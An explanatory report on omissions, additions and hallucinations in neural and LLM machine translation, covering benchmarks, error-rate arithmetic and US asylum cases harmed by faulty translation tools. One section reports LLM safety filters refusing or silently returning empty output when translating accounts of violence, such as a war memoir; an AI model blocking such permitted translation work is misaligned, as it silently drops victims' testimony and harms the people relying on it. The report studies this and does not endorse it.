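# Omissions and additions in machine translation for asylum, court and hospital use

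## What omissions and additions are, and how translation systems produce them

Machine translation uses computers to convert text or speech from one human language into another. Since the second half of the 2010s, the usual method has been neural machine translation (NMT), in which developers train a neural network on millions of sentences paired with their translations. Large language models (LLMs), the general text generators behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also translate when asked. People use both kinds of system to translate menus and emails, as well as asylum applications, court evidence and hospital discharge instructions.

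Machine translations usually read well, but a fluent translation sometimes leaves out part of what the person said or wrote, or adds something they did not say. Someone who cannot read the original may be unable to tell.

### One sentence, four errors

An *omission* is information in the source text (the original) that is missing from the translation. An *addition* is information in the translation that has no basis in the source. A *hallucination* is an addition unrelated to the source, and it can range from a few words to the whole output. A *mistranslation* translates the source content but gives it the wrong meaning.

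The table shows how each kind of error could change an invented instruction, "Take one tablet twice a day with food but do not take it with ibuprofen." Each version gives in English what a patient might read in another language.

| Error | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Omission | Take one tablet twice a day with food. |
| Addition | Take one tablet twice a day with food for ten days but do not take it with ibuprofen. |
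| Hallucination | The pharmacy is on the ground floor, next to the main entrance. |
| Mistranslation | Take one tablet every two days with food but do not take it with ibuprofen. |

These categories overlap. The sentence about the pharmacy is also a complete omission, since it keeps nothing of the instruction, and the invented ten days are a borderline case between addition and hallucination. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) defines such categories for the professional translators who marked up its NMT output in 18 language directions. It has no separate label for additions. A word counts as hallucinated if nothing in the source corresponds to it, so the ten days would qualify. To separate hallucination from mistranslation, the translators asked whether the source word and the suspect word share a broad category of meaning, whether they have any semantic link, and whether there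 is a reasonable explanation of how one led to the other. They labelled the word a hallucination only if all three answers were no. "Every two days" is clearly a mistaken rendering of "twice a day", so it is a mistranslation.

*HalOmi* grades omissions and hallucinations by extent. A word-level error covers one or two words, a partial error covers at least three words but not all, and a full error covers everything except perhaps a word or two. But extent is a poor guide to harm. If a translation system omits "do not" from the example, the patient reads an instruction to take the tablet with ibuprofen, yet the omission is only two words long and falls in the lowest grade.

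The most widely used error scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), grades by consequence instead. WMT, the annual machine translation conference whose shared tasks compare systems, has used it for human evaluation since 2021. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out its current form. A major error seriously affects how far a reader can understand, rely on or use the text, for instance through a significant loss or change of meaning. A critical error makes the entire content unfit for its purpose or poses a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm. The lost "do not" is critical by that wording. (In what follows, a critical error is any translation error that could change a decision or cause harm, such as a lost negation, dose, date or name.)

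By default, a minor error carries 1 penalty point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. Lommel and colleagues give the example of a legal translation client who tolerates 5 points per thousand words. One major error would use up that allowance, and one critical error would be five times the allowance. Under many quality systems, a text fails automatically if it contains a single critical error.

The full list of MQM error types classes machine hallucination as mistranslation and lists omission and addition separately, so a hallucination rate from one study and an addition rate from another may not measure the same thing. Disagreement between annotators also affects MQM counts. Trained linguists often disagree about the type, severity and even the boundaries of a single error, though they agree more over longer samples.

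### Writing a translation one word at a time

An NMT system first splits the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's encoder converts each token into a list of numbers that represents it in context. Its decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the source and the tokens already written. The system adds a likely token to the translation and repeats the calculation until it selects an end marker, which is a candidate at every step.

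In symbols, with *x* for the source and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the translation, the probability of the whole output is a product:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) × …

This procedure does not check whether every source word has been translated. NMT systems typically build several candidate translations at once and output the one with the highest total score, which can favour a translation that leaves out a clause. Suppose the decoder has written "Take one tablet twice a day with food" and gives a full stop a probability of 0.2 and "but" a probability of 0.8. Although "but" is more likely, the rest of the sentence, "but do not take it with ibuprofen" and its full stop, is eight tokens long. If each has a probability of 0.8, their combined probability is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the truncated sentence scores higher than the complete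 one. Developers usually offset this bias towards short translations by adjusting the score for length, which helps, but the adjusted score still does not check content.

An LLM also produces one token at a time from probabilities. Most LLMs have no separate encoder. They treat the user's instruction, the source text and the translation so far as one continuous text, and compute what is likely to come next. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* that this focus on the next token can override the constraints of the task. An NMT network can produce only translations, good or bad, but for an LLM a translation is just one of many plausible continuations.

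In both designs the words already written weigh on the next one, and that is where fluency can get the better of fidelity. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, give a German sentence complaining that bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm. An NMT system turned it into a statement that the hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. One word of the source survived. Once "The hotel is located in" stands on the page, the rest follows easily from the many hotel descriptions on the web, whatever the German said. (Guerreiro and colleagues define hallucination by detachment from the source. They include meaningless repetition in it and count incomplete translations separately.)

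A translation system can still be using the source when it hallucinates. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, took 50,000 English sentences from the training data of an English–Chinese system and damaged them by deleting letters, capitalising words or inserting a stray token. They then collected the cases in which a decent translation had given way to something entirely different. For each output token, they calculated what share of the prediction came from the source and what share from the translation so far, with the two shares adding up to 1. The source share was slightly higher in these cases, by about 0.1, when it should have dropped if the system had stopped using the source.

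The pattern of contributions within the source had changed. A few source tokens supplied most of the contribution, and they stayed the same at almost every step, whereas in a sound translation the contributions shifted as the sentence advanced. The system was in effect producing fluent text around a fixed fragment of the original. These sentences had been artificially damaged, but a detector that Xu and colleagues built on these two patterns also found hallucinations in undamaged English–Chinese and German–English text, so the finding is probably not an artefact of the damage.

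### Known causes

Omissions and additions can start in the training data. Developers gather most sentence pairs automatically, and some pairs do not match because one side lacks a clause or the two sides come from different passages. These pairs give the network examples of omitted and invented content to learn from. Xu and colleagues review earlier experiments that link hallucinations on clean input to this kind of noise. The experiments also found that networks trained on pairs with diverging meanings produce degenerate text more often.

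The same review traces hallucinations on damaged input to rare training examples that the network has memorised. In one example, the English–Chinese system acceptably translated a sentence saying that Republicans Abroad was not holding an election or sending delegates to a convention. When a few letters were missing ("Repulicans", "runing", "simila"), the system instead produced what looks like website boilerplate, a notice that administrators may keep or delete any content in the comments under their control. Such typing errors are common in phone messages and in forms filled in under stress, and in spoken translation, speech recognition can damage the input before translation begins.

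Low-resource languages have little text available for training, especially translated text, and the data they do have are worse. Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025) note in *AFRIDOC-MT* that translation pairs collected from the web are of poor quality for some African languages. They had translators translate English health and technology articles into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Zulu, then compared machine output with the human versions. GPT-3.5, by then an old model, often repeated words and phrases, which made its translations too long in all of these languages except Swahili.

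They also tested the effect of length. They trained LLaMAX3, an open LLM, further on single sentences from the collection and scored its translations of the health articles from 0 to 100 for overlap with the human translation. It averaged 64.1 when it received one sentence at a time and 30.0 when it received ten, and its outputs were often too short. When trained on ten-sentence passages instead, it scored 62.6 on passages of that length. So most of the drop came from the mismatch in length between the training examples and the text being translated.

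General-purpose LLMs also have trouble with whole documents. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) compared translating a document in one go with translating it segment by segment. On the ten longest documents in the test set, the one-go translations were clearly shorter than the human ones, and translating in segments narrowed the gap. Length is only indirect evidence of omission, since a translation can be short and complete. Wu and colleagues found that hallucinations were most frequent in texts under 50 characters, rarest between 100 and 499, and more frequent again as texts grew longer.

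Those tests used models that are now one or more generations old, but some newer ones still drop text. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations of Pali texts from an early Buddhist canon by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and found that omission or truncation was the most common kind of major error. Grok accounted for 48 such cases. GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind among the translations that diverged most from the others, and Gemini's most common major error was confusion over who did what to whom. The canon is highly repetitive and its editors abbreviate it, which makes a system more likely to skip text, so the result is weak evidence of how often a medical letter would lose a line.

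### What LLMs add to the list

An LLM translates by following an instruction, so it can depart from the instruction as well as from the source. Wu and colleagues call any such departure a hallucination, a much broader use of the word than in this report. They include text left untranslated, as when a system told to put a casual message into Chinese returned a tidied-up English paraphrase. They also include output in the wrong language, such as Chinese when the user had requested Japanese, and invented continuations and details. For example, one model translated a remark about getting a television box for upstairs and added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Of the errors in their collection, wrong-language output made up 69.2% for GPT-4o-mini, while invented additions made up 68.8% for Qwen3-Max.

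LLMs also sometimes add chat remarks to their translations. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, examined translations that eight LLMs produced for WMT 2024 and found several that offered alternative versions or explained their choices, mostly on short inputs with little context. GPT-4 did almost none of this and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the most. Telling a model to output only the translation worked quite well as a remedy. A recent count suggests that such remarks are now rare. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers had a model convert 17,495 sentences from African American English into standard American English and discarded five because the model had added commentary.

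Missing translations are a more serious problem for testimony. The safety filters on some LLMs block violent or sexual content, and a filter may not distinguish between producing such content and translating someone's account of it. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, measured the effect by using Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier who spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria. The model left 208 of the 755 Ottoman Turkish sentences untranslated, and 174 (23%) were still missing after a second attempt. With a German version, 19% of the sentences were missing and the blocks fell into similar categories, which suggests that the cause was the content rather than the rarity of the language. Tekgürler connects this to present-day victims of war whose accounts need translating for legal proceedings.

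That result comes from one book and one 2024 model, and the losses on other material were much smaller. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports empty responses for 0.55% of a general set of sentences with GPT-3.5 and 0.12% with PaLM-2, an older Google model. The blocking was erratic. A sentence about an apartment exploding was translated into Polish but triggered the filter when translated into Czech. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a small Llama model refused up to 8% of requests on some collections of social media posts, with the highest rates when the instructions told it to preserve profanity. In the 2026 dialect experiment, the filter blocked 10 of 17,495 sentences. The share of text blocked or refused evidently depends on the subject, and an account of torture or rape is more like the memoir than a general test set. Developers can also remove refusals. *Translate,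 then Detect* (2025) found that a version of Llama 3.1 with further training for translation never refused toxic text.

A refusal with an explanation is visible to the reader, but Briakou and colleagues found that some models return an empty output instead. If software translates a statement sentence by sentence and joins the results, an empty output causes an omission, and nothing in the translation shows that a sentence is missing.

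### The duty to render everything

Human interpreters and translators in courts and hospitals have a professional duty to convey the message without adding or omitting anything. Translation quality standards contain the same idea. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working list of terms for the MQM translation error scheme, defines accuracy as reflecting the meaning of the source "with nothing added, deleted, or changed", except for differences that the client's specifications authorise.

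The duty does not require word-for-word translation. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) warns annotators against marking every omission as an error, because a good translation often drops what the target language does not need. Testimony leaves less room for such omissions, because a hesitation or repetition may affect whether a judge believes the witness. An interpreter who misses something can ask the speaker to repeat it, whereas the translation systems described above ordinarily produce the next token without asking.

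Dale and colleagues had their annotators set incomprehensible translations aside because anyone can see that they are bad without looking at the source. A fluent omission or hallucination shows up only in a comparison with the source and can mislead the reader into trusting it. Omissions are the hardest fluent errors to see. Under the annotation guide in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators mark additions in the translation but can mark omissions only in the source, because the translation contains nothing to mark. When a passage is left in the original language, the reader can at least see that something is missing. But if a translation leaves out a mention of ibuprofen, a patient who reads "Take one tablet twice a day with food" has a complete instruction and no reason to ask about ibuprofen.

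## How often it happens: what the benchmarks measured

Published figures for how often machine translation invents content range from zero to 84%. Systems do far worse in some languages than in others, which explains part of that range, but much of it comes from how researchers chose their sentences and defined an error. To interpret an error rate, a reader needs to know which system translated what, how the researchers selected the sentences, and what they divided the error count by. Two of the largest counts also exclude omissions.

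### Older NMT systems in more than 100 directions

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) counted hallucinations in the output of M2M-100, a family of NMT models that Meta trained on 7.5 billion sentences from the web to translate among 100 languages. The study tested versions with 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), along with SMaLL100, a 330-million-parameter model that learned from the largest version. In the main test, each model translated 2,009 Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, in both directions (64 in total).

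The study used software to count hallucinations. One detector flagged translations that drew unusually little on the source, and another flagged those in which four-word sequences recurred far more often than in the original. In one case, a Welsh sentence about tourists visiting landmarks became an English sentence about prime numbers. The detectors would probably miss an invented date in an otherwise sound sentence, and the study did not count omissions.

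The table gives the average share of sentences with a hallucination, with languages split into three groups by how much training text exists for them. The figure in brackets is the share for the median translation direction.

| Model | Low-resource (16 directions) | Mid-resource (38 directions) | High-resource (10 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418 million | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.25% (0.05%) | 0.025% (0%) |
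| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 12.5% (1.4%) | 0.11% (0%) | 0.010% (0%) |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.034% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| SMaLL100 | 2.4% (0.6%) | 0.055% (0.02%) | 0.005% (0%) |

For the 12-billion-parameter model, the average rate across the 16 low-resource directions was above 11%, but a few very bad directions pulled it up. Half had rates of about 2% or less, so "over 10% for low-resource languages" doesn't describe a typical direction.

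By contrast, the largest model produced no detected hallucinations in 20,090 translations across the ten high-resource directions, which pair English with French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The true rate could still be above zero. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of items, or about 1 in 6,700 here. The detector was also bound to find very little in languages such as German or Spanish, because Guerreiro and colleagues had set its threshold to pick out the lowest-scoring 0.02% of translations on other high-resource test sets, in line with rates that earlier researchers had reported. The contrast between the language groups is a more reliable finding because it is much too large for the threshold to explain.

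SMaLL100 hallucinated least in low-resource languages, although it is the smallest of the four models. Its developers trained it on equal amounts of text for each translation direction and used a design that probably makes it rely more on the source. Its translations were not better overall. A hallucination rate does not count bad translations that are still based on the source.

Hallucination rates also varied with the direction of translation. The 418-million-parameter model hallucinated in 6.2% of translations out of English and 1.8% of those into it, while the 1.2-billion-parameter model did so in 4.1% and 2.3%. In an English-speaking country, a hospital's instructions are translated out of English and an asylum seeker's statement into it, so on this evidence the patient was more likely to receive a hallucinated translation. When neither language was English, some directions failed almost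 completely. The 1.2-billion-parameter model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations in directions with little or no paired training text, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu. On a separate test set from the WMT conference, the hallucination rate for Hausa to and from English averaged 47.6% with the smallest M2M-100 model and 9.4% with the largest.

Some of the invented text was abusive. More than one in eight Tamil hallucinations contained a term from a list of toxic words. The same phrases appeared in translations of unrelated sentences and in the output of different models, and the researchers found exact matches in the web text that the training data came from. If this happened in translated testimony, the reader would attribute the abuse to the speaker.

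### Pashto and medical text

The study then tested translation between English and nine other languages on 2,100 sentences about COVID-19 from sources such as medical papers, news articles and government health announcements. The only low-resource languages in this test were Pashto and Swahili, each translated to and from English. In those four directions, the largest model hallucinated in 0.6% of the medical sentences, or about 1 in 170, compared with 1.0% of the Wikipedia sentences. The smallest M2M-100 model hallucinated in 6.3% of the medical sentences and 7.8% of the Wikipedia ones. Earlier experiments with small models had found that specialised text made hallucination worse. M2M-100 did not show this effect, perhaps because the billions of web sentences it was trained on already included many medical ones.

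English to Pashto was probably worse than the average for the group. All four models had their lowest quality score there among the 18 medical directions. On COMET, an automatic measure of quality, the largest model scored 71 for English to Pashto, compared with 80 for both English to Swahili and Pashto to English. Among low-resource languages, M2M-100's hallucination rates rose as its COMET scores fell, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.85 on the Wikipedia sentences. COMET scores are not strictly comparable across languages, so this evidence supports a ranking at most.

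### What the same study found about ChatGPT

The study gives no overall hallucination rate for ChatGPT on ordinary text. Guerreiro and colleagues left ChatGPT out of the counts above because their main detector needs access to a model's internal calculations, which OpenAI does not provide. On undamaged text, they used ChatGPT only as a fallback to retranslate sentences that had made another model hallucinate, and its translations almost never contained senseless repetition. Its hallucination rates come from a separate test, in which the researchers introduced the same kinds of small errors that Xu and colleagues had used into English sentences and had the models translate them into 31 languages. They counted a hallucination when a model's translation overlapped reasonably well with the human version before the errors were added but hardly at all afterward.

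ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had no such collapses in the five high-resource languages. Its average rate was 0.18% in 19 mid-resource languages and 0.06% in seven low-resource ones. The low-resource rate may be lower partly because of how the researchers selected sentences. They used only the fifth of eligible sentences that the models had translated best, which excluded any sentence that one of the models had already failed to translate in a given language. ChatGPT's failures also differed from those of NMT. For a sentence about Luxembourg, it replied in Vietnamese that the text could not be translated because it was in English. Repeating the request produced a proper translation in the vast majority of cases.

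### A sample full of failures

The 2023 M2M-100 study covered many sentences, but no one read them. For *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues used a much smaller sample, 144 to 197 translations per direction, and had professional translators mark every omission and hallucination.

The translations came from the smallest NLLB-200 model, a 600-million-parameter successor to M2M-100. Dale and colleagues chose it because it was popular and because they expected it to fail most. The 18 directions pair English with high-resource languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), and also include Spanish–Yoruba both ways. The source sentences came from Wikipedia and, for many directions, from online comments, whose slang and typing errors are more likely to cause translation errors.

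A random sample would have contained too few failures to study. The researchers therefore scored the translations with automatic detectors, then selected some purely at random, some at random with odds that favoured suspicious-looking translations, and some because they had the worst scores. Only about a quarter of the final collection, 747 of 2,865 translations, was chosen purely at random. For Kashmiri to English, the researchers chose 40 translations purely at random and 57 because they had the worst scores.

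In every direction, at least 3% of the sampled sentences contained a hallucination and at least 17% contained an omission. These figures are not error rates for NLLB-200 or for machine translation in general, because the sample is rich in failures, which is an advantage for *HalOmi*'s purpose of testing detectors. The random part of the sample, with 40 sentences per direction, is too small to estimate a rate. If a system made an error in 1 sentence in 100, a random 40 would contain no errors about two times in three.

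One pattern in *HalOmi* may still hold elsewhere. The lowest share of omissions in any translation direction was far above the lowest share of hallucinations, even though the researchers had picked their suspicious cases with tools that others had used to find hallucinations. This suggests that omissions are more common. But *HalOmi* counts both small and large omissions, and many of them are harmless. In one, a sentence about televisions lost the words "in a way" when translated into Spanish. In another, the model translated a statement that the discovery of a tomb had made its occupant famous but dropped the whole next sentence, which explained that robbers had emptied many other tombs and left this one almost untouched.

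### HalloMTBench: one in three, or one in 3,000

Wu and colleagues found hallucination rates at or near zero when they ran leading LLMs on *HalOmi* and similar older test sets. They built HalloMTBench, published in October 2025, to find sentences on which LLMs do fail. It reports two very different figures, and the wrong one is easier to quote.

The benchmark draws on 4.07 million English sentences from WMT 2024 material and a large web collection, 370,000 for each of 11 target languages. Four LLMs (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max) each translated every sentence, producing about 16 million translations. Three other LLMs judged the translations, and five professional linguists examined those that at least two of the three had flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 cases, which make up the benchmark, and sorted them into four types: text left untranslated, output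 in the wrong language, invented additions, and repetition.

Wu and colleagues next had 17 LLMs translate the source sentences of those 5,435 cases. GPT-4o-mini hallucinated least, in 33.19% of its translations, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (33.53%) and GPT-4o (33.61%). Most of the rest were below 58%, but Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small model from ByteDance, reached 83.99%.

These percentages do not mean that GPT-4o-mini invents something in every third sentence, because the test includes only sentences on which at least one of four LLMs, including GPT-4o-mini, had already failed. The test can rank models, but the ranking also has a weakness: all three judges were LLMs, and two of them were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

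For a rate, the useful denominator is the 16 million. Dividing 5,435 by 16.28 million gives 0.033%, or roughly 1 translation in 3,000.

The true figure is almost certainly higher. The linguists saw only what the judges had flagged, so they never saw a hallucination that two judges had missed. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists on 93.68% of the invented additions and on nearly all cases of the other types. But they measured this on the 5,435 confirmed cases, which the same judges had picked out, so the agreement rate shows that the judges are consistent but doesn't measure how much they miss. The definition of an addition is also narrow, since the judges were instructed to flag specific factual information with no basis in the source, and the scheme excludes minor additions.

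More importantly for testimony and medical instructions, the scheme has no category for omissions. If one of the four LLMs dropped "do not" from a sentence and translated the rest correctly, none of the four labels would apply and the sentence would count as sound. Ordinary mistranslations would also count as sound. So 1 in 3,000 is a lower bound on the rate of the benchmark's four types of failure, and it doesn't measure how often LLMs leave something out.

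The figure may be too high as an estimate of errors that readers would miss. Most of the cases from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are in the wrong language, and a reader who expects Japanese and gets Chinese notices at once. Wrong-language output also helps explain why rates differ between target languages, since models asked for Portuguese often produced Spanish. With 1.48 million translations per language, Portuguese had 1,025 confirmed cases, or about 1 in 1,400, and Chinese had 51, or about 1 in 29,000.

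Length matters more to someone translating an interview, because short answers are common in hearings and consultations and give a model little context. For texts under 50 characters, the rate was about 0.24%, or 1 in 400, several times the overall figure. However, HalloMTBench covers only 11 high-resource language pairs, all from English, so it doesn't measure how LLMs translate from Pashto or Tigrinya into English.

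### Larger annotated collections

*HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger human-annotated collection than *HalOmi*. It contains 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 samples per pair, and professional translators marked the exact words they judged to be hallucinated. An error that occurs once in 1,000 sentences would turn up about eight to ten times per language pair, whereas the random part of *HalOmi* would usually miss it. But *HAT* was built to train and test detectors, and developers of such collections often deliberately include extra failures, as Dale and colleagues did. The share of hallucinations in *HAT* shows how often they occur in real use only if its translations are a random sample.

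The annual WMT evaluation is closer to ordinary output because its annotators mark whatever the competing systems produced rather than seeking out failures. These annotators are professional translators, who label each error under the MQM scheme. In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) extracted the omissions and additions from the 2024 annotations for English–German and Japanese–Chinese, about 3,000 translated documents per pair. Omissions covered between 0.2% and 1.1% of the characters, depending on the language pair.

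In a statement of 20,000 characters, or around 200 sentences of ordinary length, a loss of 0.2% is 40 characters, or one short phrase. A loss of 1.1% is 220 characters, or about two full sentences. The figures don't show whether the missing text is in one place or in twenty, and they are averages over all the 2024 systems in the evaluation, including weak ones. Still, this is the only count here in which people looked for omissions in output that nobody had selected for being bad, and they found omissions in both language pairs.

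### Models from 2026

The most recent models with a published count of this kind are GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *From Outliers to Errors*, the audit of Pali scripture translations in which omission or truncation was the most common major error, tested each model on the same 1,700 passages in May 2026. It compared each of the 6,800 English translations with three published human translations of the same passage.

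A program first converted every English version into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It measured how far the LLM's version was from the average of the three human versions, and divided this by the human versions' own average distance. A result of 1.0 means that the LLM's version was about as far from the average as a typical human translation. The researchers called this ratio drift and sent the 1,203 translations that scored above 1.5 to a panel of three other LLMs. The panel classified each one as a legitimate variation, a minor error or a major error, without being told which model had produced it. The researchers checked the panel against 300 cases they had judged themselves.

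Most of the unusual translations were fine. The panel accepted about 80% of those between 1.5 and 2.0 as valid and found major errors in 7.9%. Above 3.0, 51.6% had major errors. For Grok 4.3, the panel found major errors in 27.6% of all the translations it judged and 74.4% of those above 3.0.

As with HalloMTBench, these percentages describe a selected group. GPT-5.5's nine major errors amount to about 1 in 190 of all 1,700 passages, and Grok 4.3's 48 omissions or truncations to about 1 in 35. The rates per sentence would be lower, because a passage is longer than a sentence, with a median of 34 Pali words. But the panel's count leaves out the 5,597 translations below the threshold. The researchers' check indicates that major errors are much rarer in those translations, though low drift does not rule them out.

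The method is also more likely to catch some errors than others. A translation that loses half a passage will move a long way from the human versions, whereas one that loses the word "not" may hardly move. This may partly explain why omission and truncation head the list, although the panel did catch some reversed negations. The set-up may also have increased omissions. The researchers turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or to its minimum and sent the passages in batches of about 3,000 tokens, and LLMs are more prone to shorten their output when they have a lot to translate at once. The audit does show that leading models of spring 2026 still dropped text, and that they differed greatly in how often.

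### From a sentence to a whole statement

A rate of 1 sentence in 3,000 sounds negligible. But a person whose case rests on a written statement needs to know the chance that the statement contains an error somewhere. Let *p* be the error rate per sentence and *n* the number of sentences. If errors are independent of one another, each sentence is sound with probability 1 − *p*, all of them are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one error is what remains:

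P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 in 3,000 sentences contains an error, a 200-sentence statement has about a 6% chance of containing at least one. The table also covers a short leaflet and a long interview transcript.

| Errors per sentence | 20 sentences | 200 sentences | 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.7% | 6% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

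Only the first row comes from a measurement, the HalloMTBench lower bound for English into high-resource languages. The other two rates are assumptions that show how quickly the risk grows, but they are plausible for harder languages. The largest M2M-100 model hallucinated on 0.6% of medical sentences in Pashto and Swahili, which falls between the two assumed rates. At 0.6%, a 200-sentence document has a 70% chance of at least one hallucination. That model is old, and a current one would probably do better, but the benchmarks described here contain no comparable figure for a current model in those languages.

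The calculation's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster, because whatever causes one in a sentence is often present in the next. A safety filter like the one that blocked parts of the Ottoman soldier's memoir is likely to block several neighbouring sentences about torture. Clustering concentrates the errors in fewer people's statements. If the rate is 1 in 100 but errors always come in runs of ten sentences, about 18% of 200-sentence statements would contain an error, compared with 87% if errors were independent, and each affected statement would have lost or gained a whole passage.

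The table also treats all errors alike. Most errors, such as a dropped "in a way", will not matter, but a dropped "not" in the account of an arrest may decide the case. Neither the M2M-100 counts nor the HalloMTBench counts separate the two kinds. The chance of a critical error is *p* multiplied by the share of errors that are critical, and these studies do not report that share for testimony or medical instructions.

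### Text that nobody has sampled

The sentences in these collections come from encyclopedia articles, COVID-19 information, web pages, online comments, WMT test documents and Buddhist scripture. None come from real asylum files, court evidence or hospital letters. An asylum statement is a first-person account, often about violence and given in a dialect by someone with little schooling. It includes names and dates that the reader will later check against an interview. Any of these features could raise the error rate, but the benchmarks cannot show by how much.

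The published rates for translation into English are probably too low for testimony, because the test sentences were easier to translate. The Wikipedia sentences in the M2M-100 study were written in English and then translated into the other languages by professionals. A model translating "from Pashto" was therefore given a polished translation of an English encyclopedia sentence. The COVID-19 material also began in English. A sentence that an Afghan applicant dictated or typed on a phone is harder to translate.

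Confidentiality is presumably one obstacle to a better count, and the sample size required is another. A court or asylum office that wanted to show that a system errs in fewer than 1 sentence in 3,000 would need a translator to check translations of a random sample of its own documents against the originals. By the same rule of three as before, the translator would have to check about 9,000 sentences without finding an error.

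## Machine-translated asylum applications in the United States

No US immigration agency appears to have published a check of that kind on its own files. The public evidence is a small set of cases, most of which journalists reported in 2023. The cases date from about 2020 to 2023 and involve the translation tools of those years. Almost all come from one group, Respond Crisis Translation, a network of human translators who work with refugees and their lawyers.

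### The reported cases

A Pashto-speaking Afghan woman told US interviewers that she had gone through a particular event alone. Her written application, in English, seemed to mention other people with her, and a judge rejected her claim because the two accounts did not match. Uma Mirkhail, a translator at Respond, reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in the woman's statement. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) relies on Mirkhail's account and dates it to 2020. The error is a mistranslated pronoun, but it had the effect of an addition because it introduced people the woman had never mentioned.

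Other versions of this story differ. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an unnamed translator describes the same error as recent and says the language was Dari, Afghanistan's other main language. Respond Crisis Translation's own statement, *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, mentions at least one Afghan claim rejected "in the past year". There may have been one case or several. Neither Rest of World nor PBS identifies the tool or the person who used it.

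In a second case of mistranslation, a woman fleeing domestic violence described abuse by "mi jefe", a colloquial way to refer to one's father. The software translated it literally as "my boss", and the woman was refused asylum. Browning (2025), in *The Automation of Deportation*, takes the case from a Guardian report and cites it as evidence that machine translation can fail even in Spanish, for which training text is plentiful. The error may have weakened the legal basis for her claim as well as creating an inconsistency. Asylum requires persecution on account of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Lawyers usually bring domestic violence claims under the last of these, and a family relationship can be part of the argument, but violence by an employer would not fit it.

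According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, both women eventually won their cases after human translators intervened. If so, the harm in these cases was a wrongful refusal, later corrected, and the delay and fear in between.

The longest account concerns a Brazilian man known by the pseudonym Carlos. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) held him for six months in Calexico, California, after he fled a gang that had killed his son. Carlos spoke Portuguese and could write only his name. In Browning's retelling of the Guardian report, staff who knew only English and Spanish used a translation tool to understand him, but it could not handle his regional dialect. His asylum form gave the wrong home town because the tool had mistranslated the name of his city, Belo Horizonte, as "beautiful horizon". The answer about what he had suffered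 read in part "the gangue do Buracao to shoot dead my son", with the gang's name still in Portuguese, and then said that he had been slapped "in the police". The slap could be an addition or a mistranslation, and because Carlos could not write, there is probably no original text to check it against.

*He Was Critically ill in ICE Detention*, an earlier and more detailed account by Dias in the magazine Mother Jones, differs in some details. In it, another detainee helped Carlos fill in the form in April 2020 and signed it as the preparer, and a human interpreter had worked by phone at his first screening interview. The translation app in this version belongs to a visiting doctor, who spoke to Carlos in Spanish and used the app and pictures from Google to prescribe a diet for diabetes. ICE had refused a parole request that an attorney made in early March, before the form was filled in, and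 released Carlos in May after another lawyer raised his medical records. Nothing here links the bad translation to a decision against him. The better-documented harm was in his medical care, where he reported asking for attention at least ten times without ever getting a Portuguese interpreter.

Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported in 2023 that translation tools had mistranslated time frames and turned names into months of the year. The confusion between names and months is easy to imagine in Dari, since Asad is both a common man's name and a summer month in the Afghan calendar. In another case, an app kept breaking down when time was short, and the lawyers missed a key fact in a woman's account of domestic abuse. This omission was caused by an outage, not a truncated sentence. Muhammed Yaseen, who works on Afghan languages at Respond, told Rest of World that the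 tools he had tried could not translate military ranks or some Dari terms for relatives. A former soldier who served alongside US forces may need to state his rank to show why the Taliban would be looking for him.

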